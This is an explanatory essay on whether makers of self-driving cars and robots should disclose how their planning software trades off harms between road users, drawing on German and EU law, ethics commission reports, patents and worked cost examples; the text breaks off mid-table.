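# Should developers publish the rules by which self-driving cars and robots trade off harms?

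## What harm-tradeoff rules are and what publishing them means

The software that steers, brakes and accelerates a self-driving car also divides risk between people. For example, a car may catch up with a cyclist on a two-lane road while a lorry approaches in the opposite lane. The car can stay behind the cyclist, which delays its passengers. If it overtakes before the lorry has gone by, its software has to decide how much room to leave on each side. Moving away from the cyclist makes the car less likely to knock them down but more likely to hit the lorry, and that collision would probably harm the people in the car most.

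Human drivers judge by feel how much room to give a cyclist, and often judge badly. According to *A Geometry-Informed Computer Vision Method for Detecting and Examining Overtaking Vehicles* (2026), traffic crashes in the United States killed 1,166 cyclists in 2023 and injured about 50,000. Overtaking accounts for a disproportionate share of the severe injuries and deaths, and studies with sensors on bicycles have found that a substantial share of drivers pass closer than the recommended distance. Every car in a self-driving fleet runs the same software, so the gap a company chooses applies to every cyclist its cars meet. That is why people argue over whether companies should disclose how their software divides the risk, in how much detail, and to whom.

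The planner is the part of the software that compares possible movements and picks one. A harm-tradeoff rule is whatever in the system determines which risk of death, injury or property damage it accepts to reduce another. When the planner chooses between paths past a cyclist, for example, the rule determines how much extra risk to the cyclist is acceptable for a given drop in risk to everyone else. The rule might be a table of numbers, a few lines of code, or a pattern that a neural network learned in training and that nobody wrote down.

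A Google patent gives an idea of what such a rule could look like. Dolgov and Urmson (2013), in *Controlling vehicle lateral lane positioning*, describe software that works out a desired sideways gap for each object near the car. Cyclists, motorcyclists and pedestrians get a large gap because a collision with them has more severe consequences. Large trucks get one too, because they tend to wobble. Sometimes the road is too narrow for all the gaps at once, and then the software gives each gap a weight and looks for the best compromise. The patent's own example has a fast motorcycle coming up on the right and a bridge pillar on the left. The pillar will not move sideways, so the motorcycle gets the larger weight and the wider gap. With a cyclist on one side and a lorry on the other, both have a claim to extra room, and the weights would decide how to share it out. (A patent describes a possible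 design. It is no proof that any car on the road works this way.)

Most of the evidence on this subject concerns cars, but the question arises for any embodied AI system, meaning AI that controls a machine able to cause physical harm. Dolgov and Urmson list boats, aircraft, lawn mowers, farm machinery and construction equipment among the vehicles that could use their method. If a delivery drone's motor is failing, its software may have to choose whether to land on a busy pavement, a road or a glass roof. A household robot carrying a pan of hot oil faces a similar problem on a smaller scale when a child runs into the kitchen.

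### Traffic law, safety targets and collision avoidance

A company that promises to obey the law, to be safer than human drivers and to avoid collisions has not yet disclosed its harm-tradeoff rule, because those promises don't determine how wide a gap its cars should leave around other road users.

Traffic law mostly specifies which movements are allowed. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, put an overtaking case to 18 experts on automated vehicles. A car taking a passenger to an important meeting comes up behind a cyclist riding at half its speed. A solid double yellow line forbids crossing into the opposite lane, which is empty. The car can obey the law by staying behind the cyclist or squeezing past within its own lane, or it can break the law by crossing the line to give the cyclist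 plenty of room. The experts consistently put safety first and were flexible about the line. Strict obedience can therefore conflict with the cyclist's safety, and the law does not specify how the car's planner should resolve that conflict. Even a law that requires a minimum passing distance does not settle how to divide any space beyond that minimum.

Regulators have a more demanding benchmark, the "competent and careful" human driver. United Nations guidelines for automated vehicles apply it to situations such as another car cutting in or the car ahead braking. Suryana and colleagues point out that these cases are ethically straightforward, since everybody gains if the automated car reacts well. The benchmark gives much less guidance when one person's safety comes at another's expense, because two competent and careful drivers could pass the same cyclist at quite different distances.

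A general safety target sets a goal for total harm but doesn't specify how that harm is divided among road users. In *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan start from the premise that everyone agrees self-driving cars should save lives, and Germany's official ethics commission opens its code with the same aim. Two fleets could each halve the number of road deaths, yet cyclists could make up a much larger share of the remaining deaths with one fleet than with the other.

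Even collision avoidance, which looks like the best candidate for a neutral rule, trades off harms. A car that was certain to hit nobody would have nothing to trade off, but the chance of a collision never quite reaches zero while the car is moving. One of the experts in the overtaking study observed that a car allowed no risk might not move at all. A rule that makes collisions as rare as possible still divides the remaining risk, and it does so by treating every collision as equally bad, whoever is in it.

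Many people would not choose that division. In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2022) showed people in Germany a picture of a self-driving car between two other road users and let them move the car left or right. The middle position made a collision least likely, and the instructions said that any collision would kill everyone involved. On average, people moved the car away from the side with more passengers, even though this raised the overall chance of a crash. They did much the same when they imagined themselves inside the self-driving car, where the extra risk fell on them too. Cyclists got slightly more room than a car with one occupant, though in the plain one-against-one comparison the difference was too small to rule out chance. It would be rash to set a real car's gaps by these results, because people were positioning a car in a drawing and the results include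 only the 1,807 of 4,104 people starting the survey who passed two comprehension questions. But the results do show that "just avoid collisions" is a contestable choice.

Two companies could both truthfully say that their cars minimise risk, even if one company's planner considers only the car's own risk and the other's balances it against everyone else's. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) simulated 683 traffic scenes, including junctions, merges and motorway driving, with planners that differed in whose risk they minimised. The balanced planner exposed the car to 7.5 to 8.7% more risk than the planner that considered only the car, but reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3%. A planner that considered only other people produced the highest total risk, because it put so much risk on the car. In this simplified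 simulation, other vehicles did not react to the self-driving car, so the percentages probably won't carry over to real streets.

### Dilemmas and everyday risk

Public discussion of harm-tradeoff rules usually starts with a dilemma, a situation in which every available action harms someone and the system's action determines who is harmed. These dilemmas are based on the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway tram will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the car version, the car cannot stop in time and must hit either a pedestrian or a wall.

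People in the industry tend to reply that this hardly ever happens, so there is nothing to publish. In Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (2026), David Twohig, who worked for the robotaxi company Waymo, calls the trolley problem a myth. He says a self-driving car could not, in theory, end up unable to prevent an accident. According to Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars*, manufacturers would say they are programming cars to be safe, not really programming trolley problems.

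A company that says it has no stored rule for choosing between a child and a pensioner may be telling the truth. *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars* (Nyholm, 2018) gives three reasons to think the trolley problem is a poor guide to the ethics of crashes. The thought experiment leaves out nearly everything that might matter morally on a real street. It sets aside legal and moral responsibility, which is central to real traffic. It also assumes that the outcome of each action is certain, whereas an engineer who programs a car in advance has only probabilities.

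Twohig's stronger claim, that the accident is always preventable, is harder to accept. Cars are heavy and fast, and they share the road with unpredictable people and animals, so they will not always be able to stop. Nyholm compares thinking that cars need no programming for crashes to thinking that the Titanic needed no lifeboats.

Even if dilemmas are vanishingly rare, developers still have something to publish, because the planner needs costs and thresholds for every overtaking manoeuvre. Nyholm considers a choice of program ethical when the car has different options and different people are at risk depending on which it takes. Nyholm has crashes in mind, but the car behind the cyclist also meets these criteria in everyday driving.

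The everyday case is hard to see because almost every pass ends without a collision. Krügel and Uhl borrow the idea of a "statistical trolley" from Bonnefon and colleagues: if the same situation occurs millions of times, some accidents become unavoidable in the aggregate. As an invented example, suppose a fleet overtakes cyclists with oncoming traffic 100 million times a year. With one setting, each pass has a one in ten million chance of hitting the cyclist and a one in twenty million chance of hitting the oncoming vehicle, so the fleet will hit about ten cyclists and five oncoming vehicles a year. Now suppose an engineer shifts the preferred line a few centimetres away from the bicycle, and this happens to swap the two chances. The fleet will then hit about five cyclists and ten oncoming vehicles. The total is still about fifteen, but the setting has largely determined who the victims are,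 even though no car ever faced a dilemma.

This reply may not cover emergencies, because a developer may give the car a separate routine, for instance to brake hard and stay in lane, that takes over when a crash is imminent. The everyday costs are then a poor guide to what the car does in the last second before a crash, and anyone who wants the whole rule has to ask for both parts. The industry's objection still changes what is worth asking for. A list of whom the car would kill probably doesn't exist, but any car that overtakes must have passing distances, and the costs and thresholds behind them, in some form.

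### How a system can rank harms

The form of the rules limits what a company can disclose. In a strict ordering, any reduction of a higher-ranked harm outweighs any amount of a lower-ranked one. If injury to people ranks above damage to property, a car following this rule would wreck any number of parked vehicles to slightly reduce the chance of a sprained wrist. In a weighted ordering, each harm has a numerical weight, so enough of a lesser harm can outweigh a greater one. Dolgov and Urmson's patent allows both approaches. The software can treat a gap as a hard constraint, which the car must keep, or as a soft one, which it may give up when other considerations weigh more.

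Rankings can also be specified or learned. Engineers write down a specified ordering before the system runs. A learned ordering comes from training on data or rewards, and it may not be written down anywhere. If a planner learns to overtake by imitating human drivers, many of whom pass cyclists too closely, it can accept more risk to cyclists than any engineer would have written into a rule. Many systems mix the two, and learning alone may not be enough for a car on public roads. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, said that deploying self-driving cars safely at scale takes more than better AI.

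### What "publish" can mean

Someone who asks a company to publish its harm-tradeoff rule is leaving three things open: how much of the rule, to whom, and when.

The amount of detail comes in four levels. For the car behind the cyclist they might look like this:

1. Principles. The company says that it gives special protection to vulnerable road users, meaning people with no vehicle body around them, such as pedestrians and cyclists.
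2. The ordering. The company says which harms rank above which, and whether the ranking is strict or weighted. A reader might learn that injury to a cyclist counts the same as injury to a passenger, and that both count for more than a dented door.
3. The numbers. The company gives the weights and thresholds, for example the smallest gap at which the car will overtake, and how much the risk from the lorry must rise before the car gives up some of the cyclist's room.
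4. Code or tested behaviour. The company hands over the software itself, or the results of running the car through a set of overtaking situations and measuring the gaps it left.

Each step down the list rules out more possible behaviours. Two companies could publish the same principle while their vehicles leave gaps that differ by half a metre. If a system learned its ordering of harms, there may be nothing to publish at the middle levels, because no one wrote a ranking or a table of costs. The code may not help much either, and in that case the most informative thing the company can publish is how the system behaves in tests.

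Developers can disclose a rule to the public or use restricted disclosure, which means showing it to a regulator, auditor, insurer or court but not to the public. A regulator wants to check the rule against a standard, an insurer wants to estimate what claims the cars will generate, and a court wants to find out why a particular car acted as it did. The public includes cyclists, who carry some of the risk without having bought a car or agreed to anything. It also includes people who might engage in gaming, which means changing one's behaviour to exploit knowledge of how a system decides. For example, a driver who knew exactly how readily self-driving cars give way could cut in front of them. A regulator might not ask about the rule at all. Goodall (2017), in *Risk Management*, notes that US federal guidelines asked developers to consider ethics in 2016 and that the 2017 version dropped the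 request.

Disclosing the rules before deployment lets people object while the company can still change them. In countries that use type approval, where an authority must check a vehicle model against set requirements before it can be sold, the approval process is a natural time for this disclosure. Disclosure after a crash helps establish what happened and who should pay, but it comes too late to protect the person the car hit. Software updates complicate both kinds of disclosure, because a rule published in March may be out of date by June, and a court will need the version that was running at the time of the crash.

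People who favour transparency can want quite different things. A campaigner for a cycling group might want a company to publish, before its self-driving cars arrive in the city, how much room they leave when passing cyclists, so that the group can argue for more. A lawyer for a cyclist struck by one of these cars might want its code and its records from the afternoon of the crash, and be willing to accept them under a court order that keeps them secret. A company could fully satisfy one of them and give the other nothing. It could also describe a sentence on its website about protecting vulnerable road users as transparency, though that would help neither of them.

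## What ethics commissions and regulators have ruled

Governments have settled a few of the most prominent questions about harm-tradeoff rules and left the rest to developers. German and EU law give human life the highest priority and forbid software that weighs people by their personal characteristics. Neither specifies how much extra risk to a cyclist is acceptable for a given drop in risk to everyone else, and neither requires companies to tell the public what they chose. The German law grew out of a 2017 commission report, in which the members admitted problems with their own rules.

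### The German commission's rules

In 2016 Germany's transport ministry, the BMVI, asked 14 people to write ethical guidelines for automated driving. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired the group. Its members included philosophers, lawyers, a Catholic bishop, the heads of the national motoring club and the consumer federation, and senior managers from Daimler and Volkswagen. The twenty rules they agreed on, published in BMVI's *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), had no legal force of their own.

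Rule 7 applies once a hazardous situation has become unavoidable. The software must then give people strict priority, accepting damage to animals or property if that prevents injury to a person. The commission's explanation adds that where nobody can get hurt, highly developed animals should come before ordinary property.

The commission's members recognised that putting people before property could lead to more injuries. If a car can avoid a pedestrian only by hitting a road tanker, under rule 7 it should hit the tanker, but the spilled oil may hurt more people than the car would have. Property damage could also bring down a large city's power grid. The members conceded that a car cannot consistently minimise injuries unless it also estimates the injuries that follow from damaged property. They kept the simple rule anyway because engineers could build it and it had the greatest potential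 to reduce accidents in most cases.

That defence depends on what cars could do in 2017. A planner that could recognise a tanker and estimate the effects of a spill would have less need for such a crude rule. Rule 7 also leaves out probability. Planners work with chances of injury, so somebody has to decide how likely an injury must be before preventing it takes absolute priority over protecting property, and the commission suggested no figure.

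Rule 7 also doesn't help much with the car behind the cyclist, because nothing hazardous has happened yet. That case falls under rule 5, which calls for cars to drive defensively and pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users. Taken literally, rule 5 would keep the car behind the bicycle all the way into town, so in practice a developer has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

Rule 8 covers choices between one human life and another. The commission held that nobody can standardise such decisions, or program them in a way that is beyond ethical question, because they depend on the particular situation and on how the people in it behave. Its reasoning rests partly on German criminal law, under which a driver who kills one person to save several others acts unlawfully but is not necessarily culpable. A court makes that judgement afterwards, knowing the circumstances, and the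 commission did not think programmers could readily write it as an instruction in advance.

The report's example is a car on a hillside road with several children playing ahead. A human driver could go over the cliff or risk killing the children. If the software chooses, a programmer has decided whether the driver dies, and the commission found this troubling even if the programmer decided correctly.

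This may be a good reason for the state not to decree an answer, but it is a weaker reason not to ask manufacturers for theirs. If nobody wrote a rule for the car on the hillside, its general routine for braking and steering will determine who dies. The commission did want an independent public agency to learn systematically from accidents, but that helps only after a crash.

### Counting victims

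Rule 9 strictly prohibits any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution when an accident is unavoidable. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, which seems to contradict its statement that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".

The commission uses an analogy with vaccination to distinguish programming a car from a case the Federal Constitutional Court decided in 2006. Ruling on the Aviation Security Act, a law about hijacked aircraft, the court held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save other potential victims. In that case the people who would die are known, whereas a programmer does not know who will be in a car's way years later. If the program lowers everybody's risk, it was in everyone's interest beforehand, including the people it later harms. Compulsory vaccination also injures a few people,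 but nobody knows in advance who they will be, and everyone gains from the lower risk of infection.

The argument holds only if the program reduces the risk to every road user equally. A rule that minimises the number of victims will often not meet this condition. If a car always steers away from the larger group, people who usually travel in full cars gain more than people who usually cycle alone. The cyclist can also work this out in advance, whereas in the commission's vaccine analogy nobody knows beforehand who will be harmed. So the analogy supports measures like better brakes, which help nearly everyone, much more clearly than it supports minimising the number of victims.

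The commission refused to infer that a car may sacrifice one person to save several, and classed killing or seriously injuring people by autonomous vehicles as wrong without exception. It was less sure about cases in which several lives are already in imminent danger and the only question is how many innocent people the car can save. In those cases, it seemed reasonable to choose the course in which the fewest people would die, but the members could not fully agree and recommended further study.

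The distinction makes sense for a runaway tram, where the person on the side track is safe until somebody pulls the lever, but it is much harder to apply in traffic. Whenever a car overtakes a cyclist, the cyclist and any oncoming lorry driver are both in slight danger, which rises gradually as the gaps shrink. An engineer who wanted to follow the commission would have to pick the point at which a person counts as already threatened.

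The commission thought that making people sacrifice their own lives for others was incompatible with human dignity, so a car need not put its passengers last. But rule 9 prohibits people involved in creating the risks of traffic from sacrificing those who are not involved. Somebody sitting outside a café is clearly not involved. The rule leaves unclear whether a cyclist, who takes part in traffic but adds very little to its danger, counts as involved.

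### What the commission wanted published

Rule 12 entitles the public to information about new technologies and their use. The commission wanted guidance on programming automated vehicles to be as transparent as possible, communicated to the public, and reviewed by a suitable independent body.

Rule 12 does demand openness, but about common guidance rather than the weights inside a particular company's planner. A ministry could satisfy most of it by publishing a handbook on how to program cars, even if every manufacturer kept its numbers secret. The rule clearly calls for disclosing the principles and perhaps their ordering.

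Rule 18 allows developers to use systems that keep learning while they drive if the systems make traffic safer, meet the safety requirements for vehicle control, and do not undermine the commission's other rules. That last condition is difficult to check when the system has learned the ordering. The commission suggested that a neutral body keep a central catalogue of traffic scenarios, from which it could develop common standards and perhaps acceptance tests. The rule's wording does not obviously cover a neural network that learns in the laboratory and then stays fixed until the next update, because such a network does not learn "in vehicle operation".

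### Shifting risk away from cyclists

The European Commission later put similar questions to 14 independent experts chaired by Jean-François Bonnefon, one of the researchers behind the statistical trolley. The German rules mostly cover the moments before a crash, while the group's report, *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), focuses more on how ordinary driving spreads risk.

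Their Recommendation 5 would let policymakers require cars to behave differently around groups who suffer a disproportionate share of harm for the time they spend on the road. In an invented example, cyclists account for 4% of the hours people spend on the road but 12% of the deaths, so their share of the deaths is three times their share of the time. A regulator could ask manufacturers to show how their cars will lower that ratio, for instance by slowing near cyclists or giving them more room, even if less vulnerable road users get less room as a result.

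The limit is that the total harm to any other group must not rise above its present level. In the invented fleet described earlier, moving the cars away from bicycles changed the yearly toll from ten cyclists and five oncoming vehicles to five cyclists and ten oncoming vehicles. If human drivers making the same overtakes would hit twelve oncoming vehicles, the shift is acceptable, because people in those vehicles are still safer than they are today. It is unacceptable if human drivers would hit only seven, because the shift would then leave those people less safe than they are now.

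The German vaccination argument would not support the shift in either case, since it covers only programs that lower everyone's risk equally. Bonnefon and colleagues acknowledge that they go beyond the German guidelines. They deny that giving a cyclist extra room places greater value on the cyclist's safety. In their view, it corrects an inequality that partly results from how people drive now.

It is also a test that somebody could in principle fail, which is more than one can say for "as little risk as possible".

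The evidence is hard to get. Deaths and serious injuries are so rare per kilometre that the experts warn conclusive statistics may take decades. Comparisons also mislead if the automated cars have driven mainly in good weather or on motorways. Applying Recommendation 5 requires separate figures for each group of road users, which will take even longer to collect.

Recommendation 6 treats dilemmas as an extreme case of the same problem. A car's behaviour in a dilemma is acceptable by default if the car followed the principles of risk distribution throughout the events leading to the crash, and if no reasonable earlier action would have prevented it. For the car on the hillside, this shifts attention from the choice at the cliff edge to how fast the car came round the bend. That seems right to the extent that an earlier decision could have helped, but it doesn't specify what the software should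 do in the last second.

The experts also say it may be hard to tell when ordinary risk management becomes a dilemma. They suggest that cars could be more cautious around young children and wheelchair users, for example because a child's movements are harder to predict. Rule 9 of the German commission forbids distinctions by age or physical constitution once an accident is unavoidable. A car could follow both by giving a child extra room in normal traffic and ignoring the child's age in an emergency, but its developer would have to decide when the emergency begins.

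On disclosure, the experts were responding to a public fear that developers might program cars to choose their collisions by secret or unacceptable criteria. They wanted officials and manufacturers to reassure people and involve them in discussing the consequences of Recommendation 6. They also encouraged companies to share data on dilemmas with safety agencies, if necessary by providing extracted information instead of raw data.

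Recommendation 12 calls for independent bodies, with representatives of consumers or users, to audit the algorithms. The audits are mainly meant to find bias, such as a system that recognises people with darker skin less reliably. Such bias also affects how a car trades off harms, because its planner cannot leave proper room for someone the car has failed to detect. Under Recommendation 14, people should be able to get an understandable explanation of a car's decision, particularly after something has gone wrong. The explanation might identify what change in the circumstances would have kept the car from swerving.

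Such explanations come after the event, and none of these recommendations asks a company to publish its weights in advance.

### What became law in Germany

Germany wrote part of its commission's work into section 1e of the Road Traffic Act in 2021. The Library of Congress (2021) lists an accident avoidance system among the Act's technical requirements for autonomous vehicles. The wording comes from the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), the federal government's bill, which parliament passed almost unchanged. The system must meet three conditions:

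- Its design must aim to avoid and reduce harm.
- If it cannot avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, it must take account of their importance, with human life as the highest priority.
- If it cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, it must not weight them further by personal characteristics.

Section 1e keeps rule 9's ban on using personal characteristics but omits the ban on offsetting victims and the protection for people who are not involved in traffic. It therefore does not settle whether a car may hit one person to avoid hitting two. The number of people in a group is not a personal characteristic, so a manufacturer could read the text as permitting a car to compare numbers. A constitutional lawyer might answer that the court's 2006 judgement rules out such comparisons.

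The Act is also looser than rule 7 about injuries. The commission ranked all personal injury above all property damage. Section 1e ranks human life first and other interests by their "importance", without listing them. A developer can therefore treat a bruise as less serious than a burst gas main, which is probably an improvement, but has to make that comparison itself.

Some of the Act's other requirements affect harm tradeoffs less obviously. If a broken-down lorry blocks the lane and a driverless car could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, the car must put itself into a "minimal risk" state. It can then propose a manoeuvre to a human supervisor, who decides whether to allow it. If the supervisor specifies a manoeuvre that would endanger people, the car must not carry it out. Almost every manoeuvre involves some danger, so this again requires a threshold, which the section doesn't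 set.

The manufacturer must carry out a risk assessment and show the Federal Motor Transport Authority how it did so. It must also make a binding declaration, to the authority and in the operating manual, that the vehicle meets the requirements of section 1e. Readers of the manual therefore learn that the car complies with the law on ranking harms, but the section does not require the manual to give the ranking.

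### The EU regulation

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's rules for approving driverless vehicles. They apply to vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area or along a fixed route, and to cars that park themselves. Annex II contains the performance requirements, several of which bear directly on harm tradeoffs.

In normal traffic, the system must keep "appropriate distances" from other road users, adapt to safety risks and give the highest priority to protecting human life. In critical situations, it must brake or steer to avoid foreseeable collisions and minimise the risks to people inside and outside the vehicle. Point 2.1.1.1 forbids any weighting by personal characteristics when a risk to one life or another is unavoidable. Under point 2.1.1.2, the system must not put protecting people inside the vehicle above protecting people outside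 it. Under point 2.1.2, the avoidance strategy should take account of how vulnerable the road users are.

Point 2.1.1.2 is the most specific of these. A planner that counted a passenger's death as 1 and a cyclist's death as 0.8 would violate it. Equal weights would comply, as would a higher weight for the cyclist, because the text does not forbid putting passengers second. The point settles a question that the German commission left partly open. It distinguishes people by where they are, which is much easier to program than whether they are "involved".

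Even so, it covers less than it first appears to. It protects "human life", so it is unclear whether a planner may value a passenger's broken leg above a cyclist's. It is also listed among the requirements for critical situations, so a cyclist being overtaken in ordinary traffic has to rely mainly on the word "appropriate". Points 2.1.1.1 and 2.1.1.2 use "shall", but the point about vulnerability uses only "should".

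Official guidance has not filled these gaps. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024) advises manufacturers and authorities on behalf of the European Commission's research centre, but gives no guidance on the requirements for critical situations. Neither does an addendum about testing published under the same title (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025).

The regulation lets manufacturers set their own criteria for acceptable risk. Its one figure for deaths, given in a footnote, is an indicative 10⁻⁷ per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles, each driving ten hours a day, would take just under two years to reach that total. Ciuffo and colleagues stress that the figure is only an example and that manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it.

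The figure is the same whether the person who dies is a passenger or a cyclist. The regulation's definition of unreasonable risk has a similar weakness because it compares the overall level of risk, for occupants and other road users together, with that of a manually driven vehicle. Read literally, the definition could allow a vehicle that makes cyclists worse off, provided its passengers gain more. In their Recommendation 1, Bonnefon and colleagues had instead asked that no category of road user face more risk than under conventional driving.

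The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the regulation in March 2026 but left Annex II, with its points on ranking harms, unchanged. It added an annex on automated valet parking. It also made it possible for manufacturers to sell vehicles with such systems in unlimited numbers, where the earlier scheme allowed only 1,500 registrations a year for each vehicle type.

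Under the new annex, a technical setting can determine whom a car protects. A self-parking car may go no faster than 30 km/h and must avoid every collision with a road user or obstacle in its path. The manufacturer specifies the safety distance and the "smallest relevant object", which the annex defines as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. Approval tests use an object of that size. Whether a crawling toddler is large enough to count therefore depends first on the manufacturer's specification, although the authority sets the pass and fail criteria and can ask for more tests. Parents who use the car park would have good reason to want to know the specified size.

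The regulation's rules on the operating manual give them no right to it. The manual goes to the approval authority, the owner, the operators and the relevant national authorities. The technical file is for the approval authority, and part of it stays with the manufacturer.

### Other countries and international standards

The United States briefly asked companies for more openness than Europe did. In September 2016 its road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, included ethical considerations in its Federal Automated Vehicles Policy. The agency recognised that safety, mobility and obedience to the law can conflict, and asked companies to develop their methods for resolving such conflicts transparently, with input from regulators, drivers, passengers and vulnerable road users. Compliance was voluntary, and a company could have consulted all these groups without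 publishing the weights it gave to different harms. The agency dropped the request in its new guidance of 2017.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to prepare a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for roads to be safer overall. In 2025, the government asked for evidence on what the statement should contain. It matters a great deal whether the principles also set out how to divide the remaining risk between road users.

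Chinese ethical guidelines from July 2025 include a "right to know". That right could cover anything from a notice that the car is driving itself to the penalties its planning software assigns to different outcomes. Cyclists would have the right only if it belongs to everyone on the road, not just to the person using the car.

The international standard ISO 39003:2023, on ethics and road safety in autonomous vehicles, offers guidance on ethical aspects to consider when designing a decision-making process. It leaves out the most contentious part, since it neither covers the technical method of controlling decisions nor recommends what their outcomes should be. A company could work through the standard carefully and still choose almost any passing distance.

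The newest text is UN Regulation No. 185, which sets uniform provisions for approving automated driving systems in vehicles from light quadricycles to buses and heavy lorries. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the United Nations forum that harmonises vehicle regulations adopted it in June 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* describes accompanying guidance on performance in nominal, critical and failure situations. The EU regulation uses the same three categories, so the boundary between ordinary driving and an emergency is likely to matter under the UN regulation too.

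All of these texts are about road vehicles. The German commission mentions robots that help look after patients, but only to ask whether the robots may force people to take their medicine. None of the texts contains a ranking of harms written for machines in the home, such as a robot that carries hot oil past a child.

The table compares the texts that deal most directly with how a system should handle conflicting harms.

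| Text | What it fixes | What it leaves to developers | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal policy, 2016 | No ranking; conflicts between safety, mobility and legality need attention | The ordering and all numbers | Asked for transparent development but required nothing; dropped in 2017 |
| BMVI commission rules, 2017 | People before animals and property; no use of personal features; no offsetting of victims | Probabilities, passing distances, the start of an emergency | Recommends public, independently reviewed programming guidance; not binding |
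| Bonnefon and colleagues, 2020 | Reduce unequal risk without raising any group's harm above its present level | Weights and distances, subject to benchmarks that policymakers have yet to define | Recommends audits, explanations and data sharing; not binding |
| German Road Traffic Act, section 1e, 2021 | Human life first; no weighting by personal characteristics | Whether to count victims, how to rank lesser harms, all thresholds | Restricted: risk assessment shown to the authority; the manual declares compliance |
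| European Commission regulation 2022/1426, as amended in 2026 | Human life first; no weighting by personal characteristics; people outside not subordinate to those inside | "Appropriate" distances, weights for injuries, criteria for acceptable risk | Restricted: technical file for the approval authority; manual for owners, operators and authorities |
| ISO 39003:2023 | Ethical aspects to consider during design | The decision method and its outcomes | Neither; the standard is voluntary |

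## Rules written by engineers

German and EU law require developers to put human life first, but that rule is too general for a car's planning software to apply. The software also needs a standard for how much extra risk to a cyclist is acceptable to prevent a given amount of damage to a parked car. If engineers wrote that standard down, they could in principle publish it, but how much readers would learn depends on the form they used.

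### Scoring a path

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a planner that compares paths by the risk they impose, and they released its code. Behind a cyclist, it would work roughly like this:

1. The planner generates many candidate paths for the next couple of seconds. Some stay behind the bicycle, and others pull out by different distances.
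2. A neural network predicts where each nearby road user will go, as a most likely path with a spread of uncertainty around it. From the overlap between that spread and a candidate path, the planner calculates the probability of a collision.
3. The planner estimates how badly the collision would hurt each person, on a scale from 0 to 1.
4. It multiplies probability by severity to get each person's expected harm, combines the results into a cost, and adds costs for delay and discomfort. The car starts along the cheapest path, and a moment later the planner begins again.

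The third step relies on the fact that the lighter party's speed changes more in a crash. Suppose a 1,500 kg car hits a cyclist who weighs 100 kg with the bicycle, at a closing speed of 40 km/h. The cyclist's speed changes by 37.5 km/h and the car's by 2.5 km/h. If the same car meets a 15-tonne lorry at a closing speed of 100 km/h, the car's speed changes by about 91 km/h and the lorry's by 9 km/h. Geisslinger and colleagues used American crash records to convert these speed changes into a chance of serious injury, with separate formulas for people inside a vehicle and people outside one.

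This estimate already contains moral choices. Geisslinger and colleagues ignore age and gender, and they decline to say whether death is worse than a lifelong disability. They also leave out property damage, so their harm score would be zero for both a dented door and a burning warehouse if nobody was at risk.

Engineers then need a rule for comparing paths that carry several kinds of harm. In a weighted ordering, the cost of a path *a* is

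C(a) = w₁H₁(a) + w₂H₂(a) + … + wₙHₙ(a)

where Hₖ(a) is the expected amount of harm *k* on that path (its probability times its severity) and wₖ is the weight of that harm. The planner picks the path with the lowest total.

In a strict ordering, the planner compares the highest-ranked harm first. Path *a* beats path *b* if

H₁(a) < H₁(b), or if H₁(a) = H₁(b) and H₂(a) < H₂(b),

and so on down the list. A lower-ranked harm matters only when the paths tie on everything above it.

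### Brake or swerve

In an invented example, a cyclist falls in front of a car. If the car brakes in a straight line, there is a 2% risk that it will seriously injure the cyclist. If it swerves into a row of parked vehicles, it will certainly do 20,000 euros of damage, with a 0.1% risk of seriously injuring the car's occupant.

A car that strictly ranks avoiding injury above avoiding property damage will swerve, whatever the repairs would cost, because the risk of injury is 0.1% if it swerves and 2% if it doesn't.

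With a weighted ordering, whether the car brakes or swerves depends on the price, W euros, that its engineers put on a serious injury. Braking costs 0.02W and swerving costs 20,000 + 0.001W, so swerving is cheaper only if W is above about 1.05 million euros. The car will swerve if its engineers chose 2 million and brake if they chose 500,000.

Both calculations treat the cyclist's injury and the occupant's as equally bad. A car whose engineers ranked the occupant's injury strictly above the cyclist's would also fit the description "people before property", but it would brake, because only swerving puts the occupant at risk.

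Suppose swerving would avert only a one-in-a-million risk of injury. A car with the strict ordering still swerves and does 20,000 euros of damage, which works out at 20 billion euros per injury averted. A workable system therefore needs a threshold below which it ignores a risk. The principle behind the German commission's rule 7, "people before property", does not specify one.

A weighted ordering avoids this problem, but someone has to set the price of an injury. At 2 million euros per injury, a one-in-a-million risk of injury counts as a cost of two euros, and the car brakes.

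### Google's example costs

A Google patent contains a complete set of example weights. Teller and Lombrozo (2014), in *Consideration of risks in active sensing for an autonomous vehicle*, describe a car that has stopped behind a large truck and cannot see the traffic light properly. It could move into the left-hand lane for a better view. The software adds up the cost of what might go wrong if it does:

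| Event | Cost if it happens | Probability | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian who runs into the road | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
| Being hit by an oncoming vehicle | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
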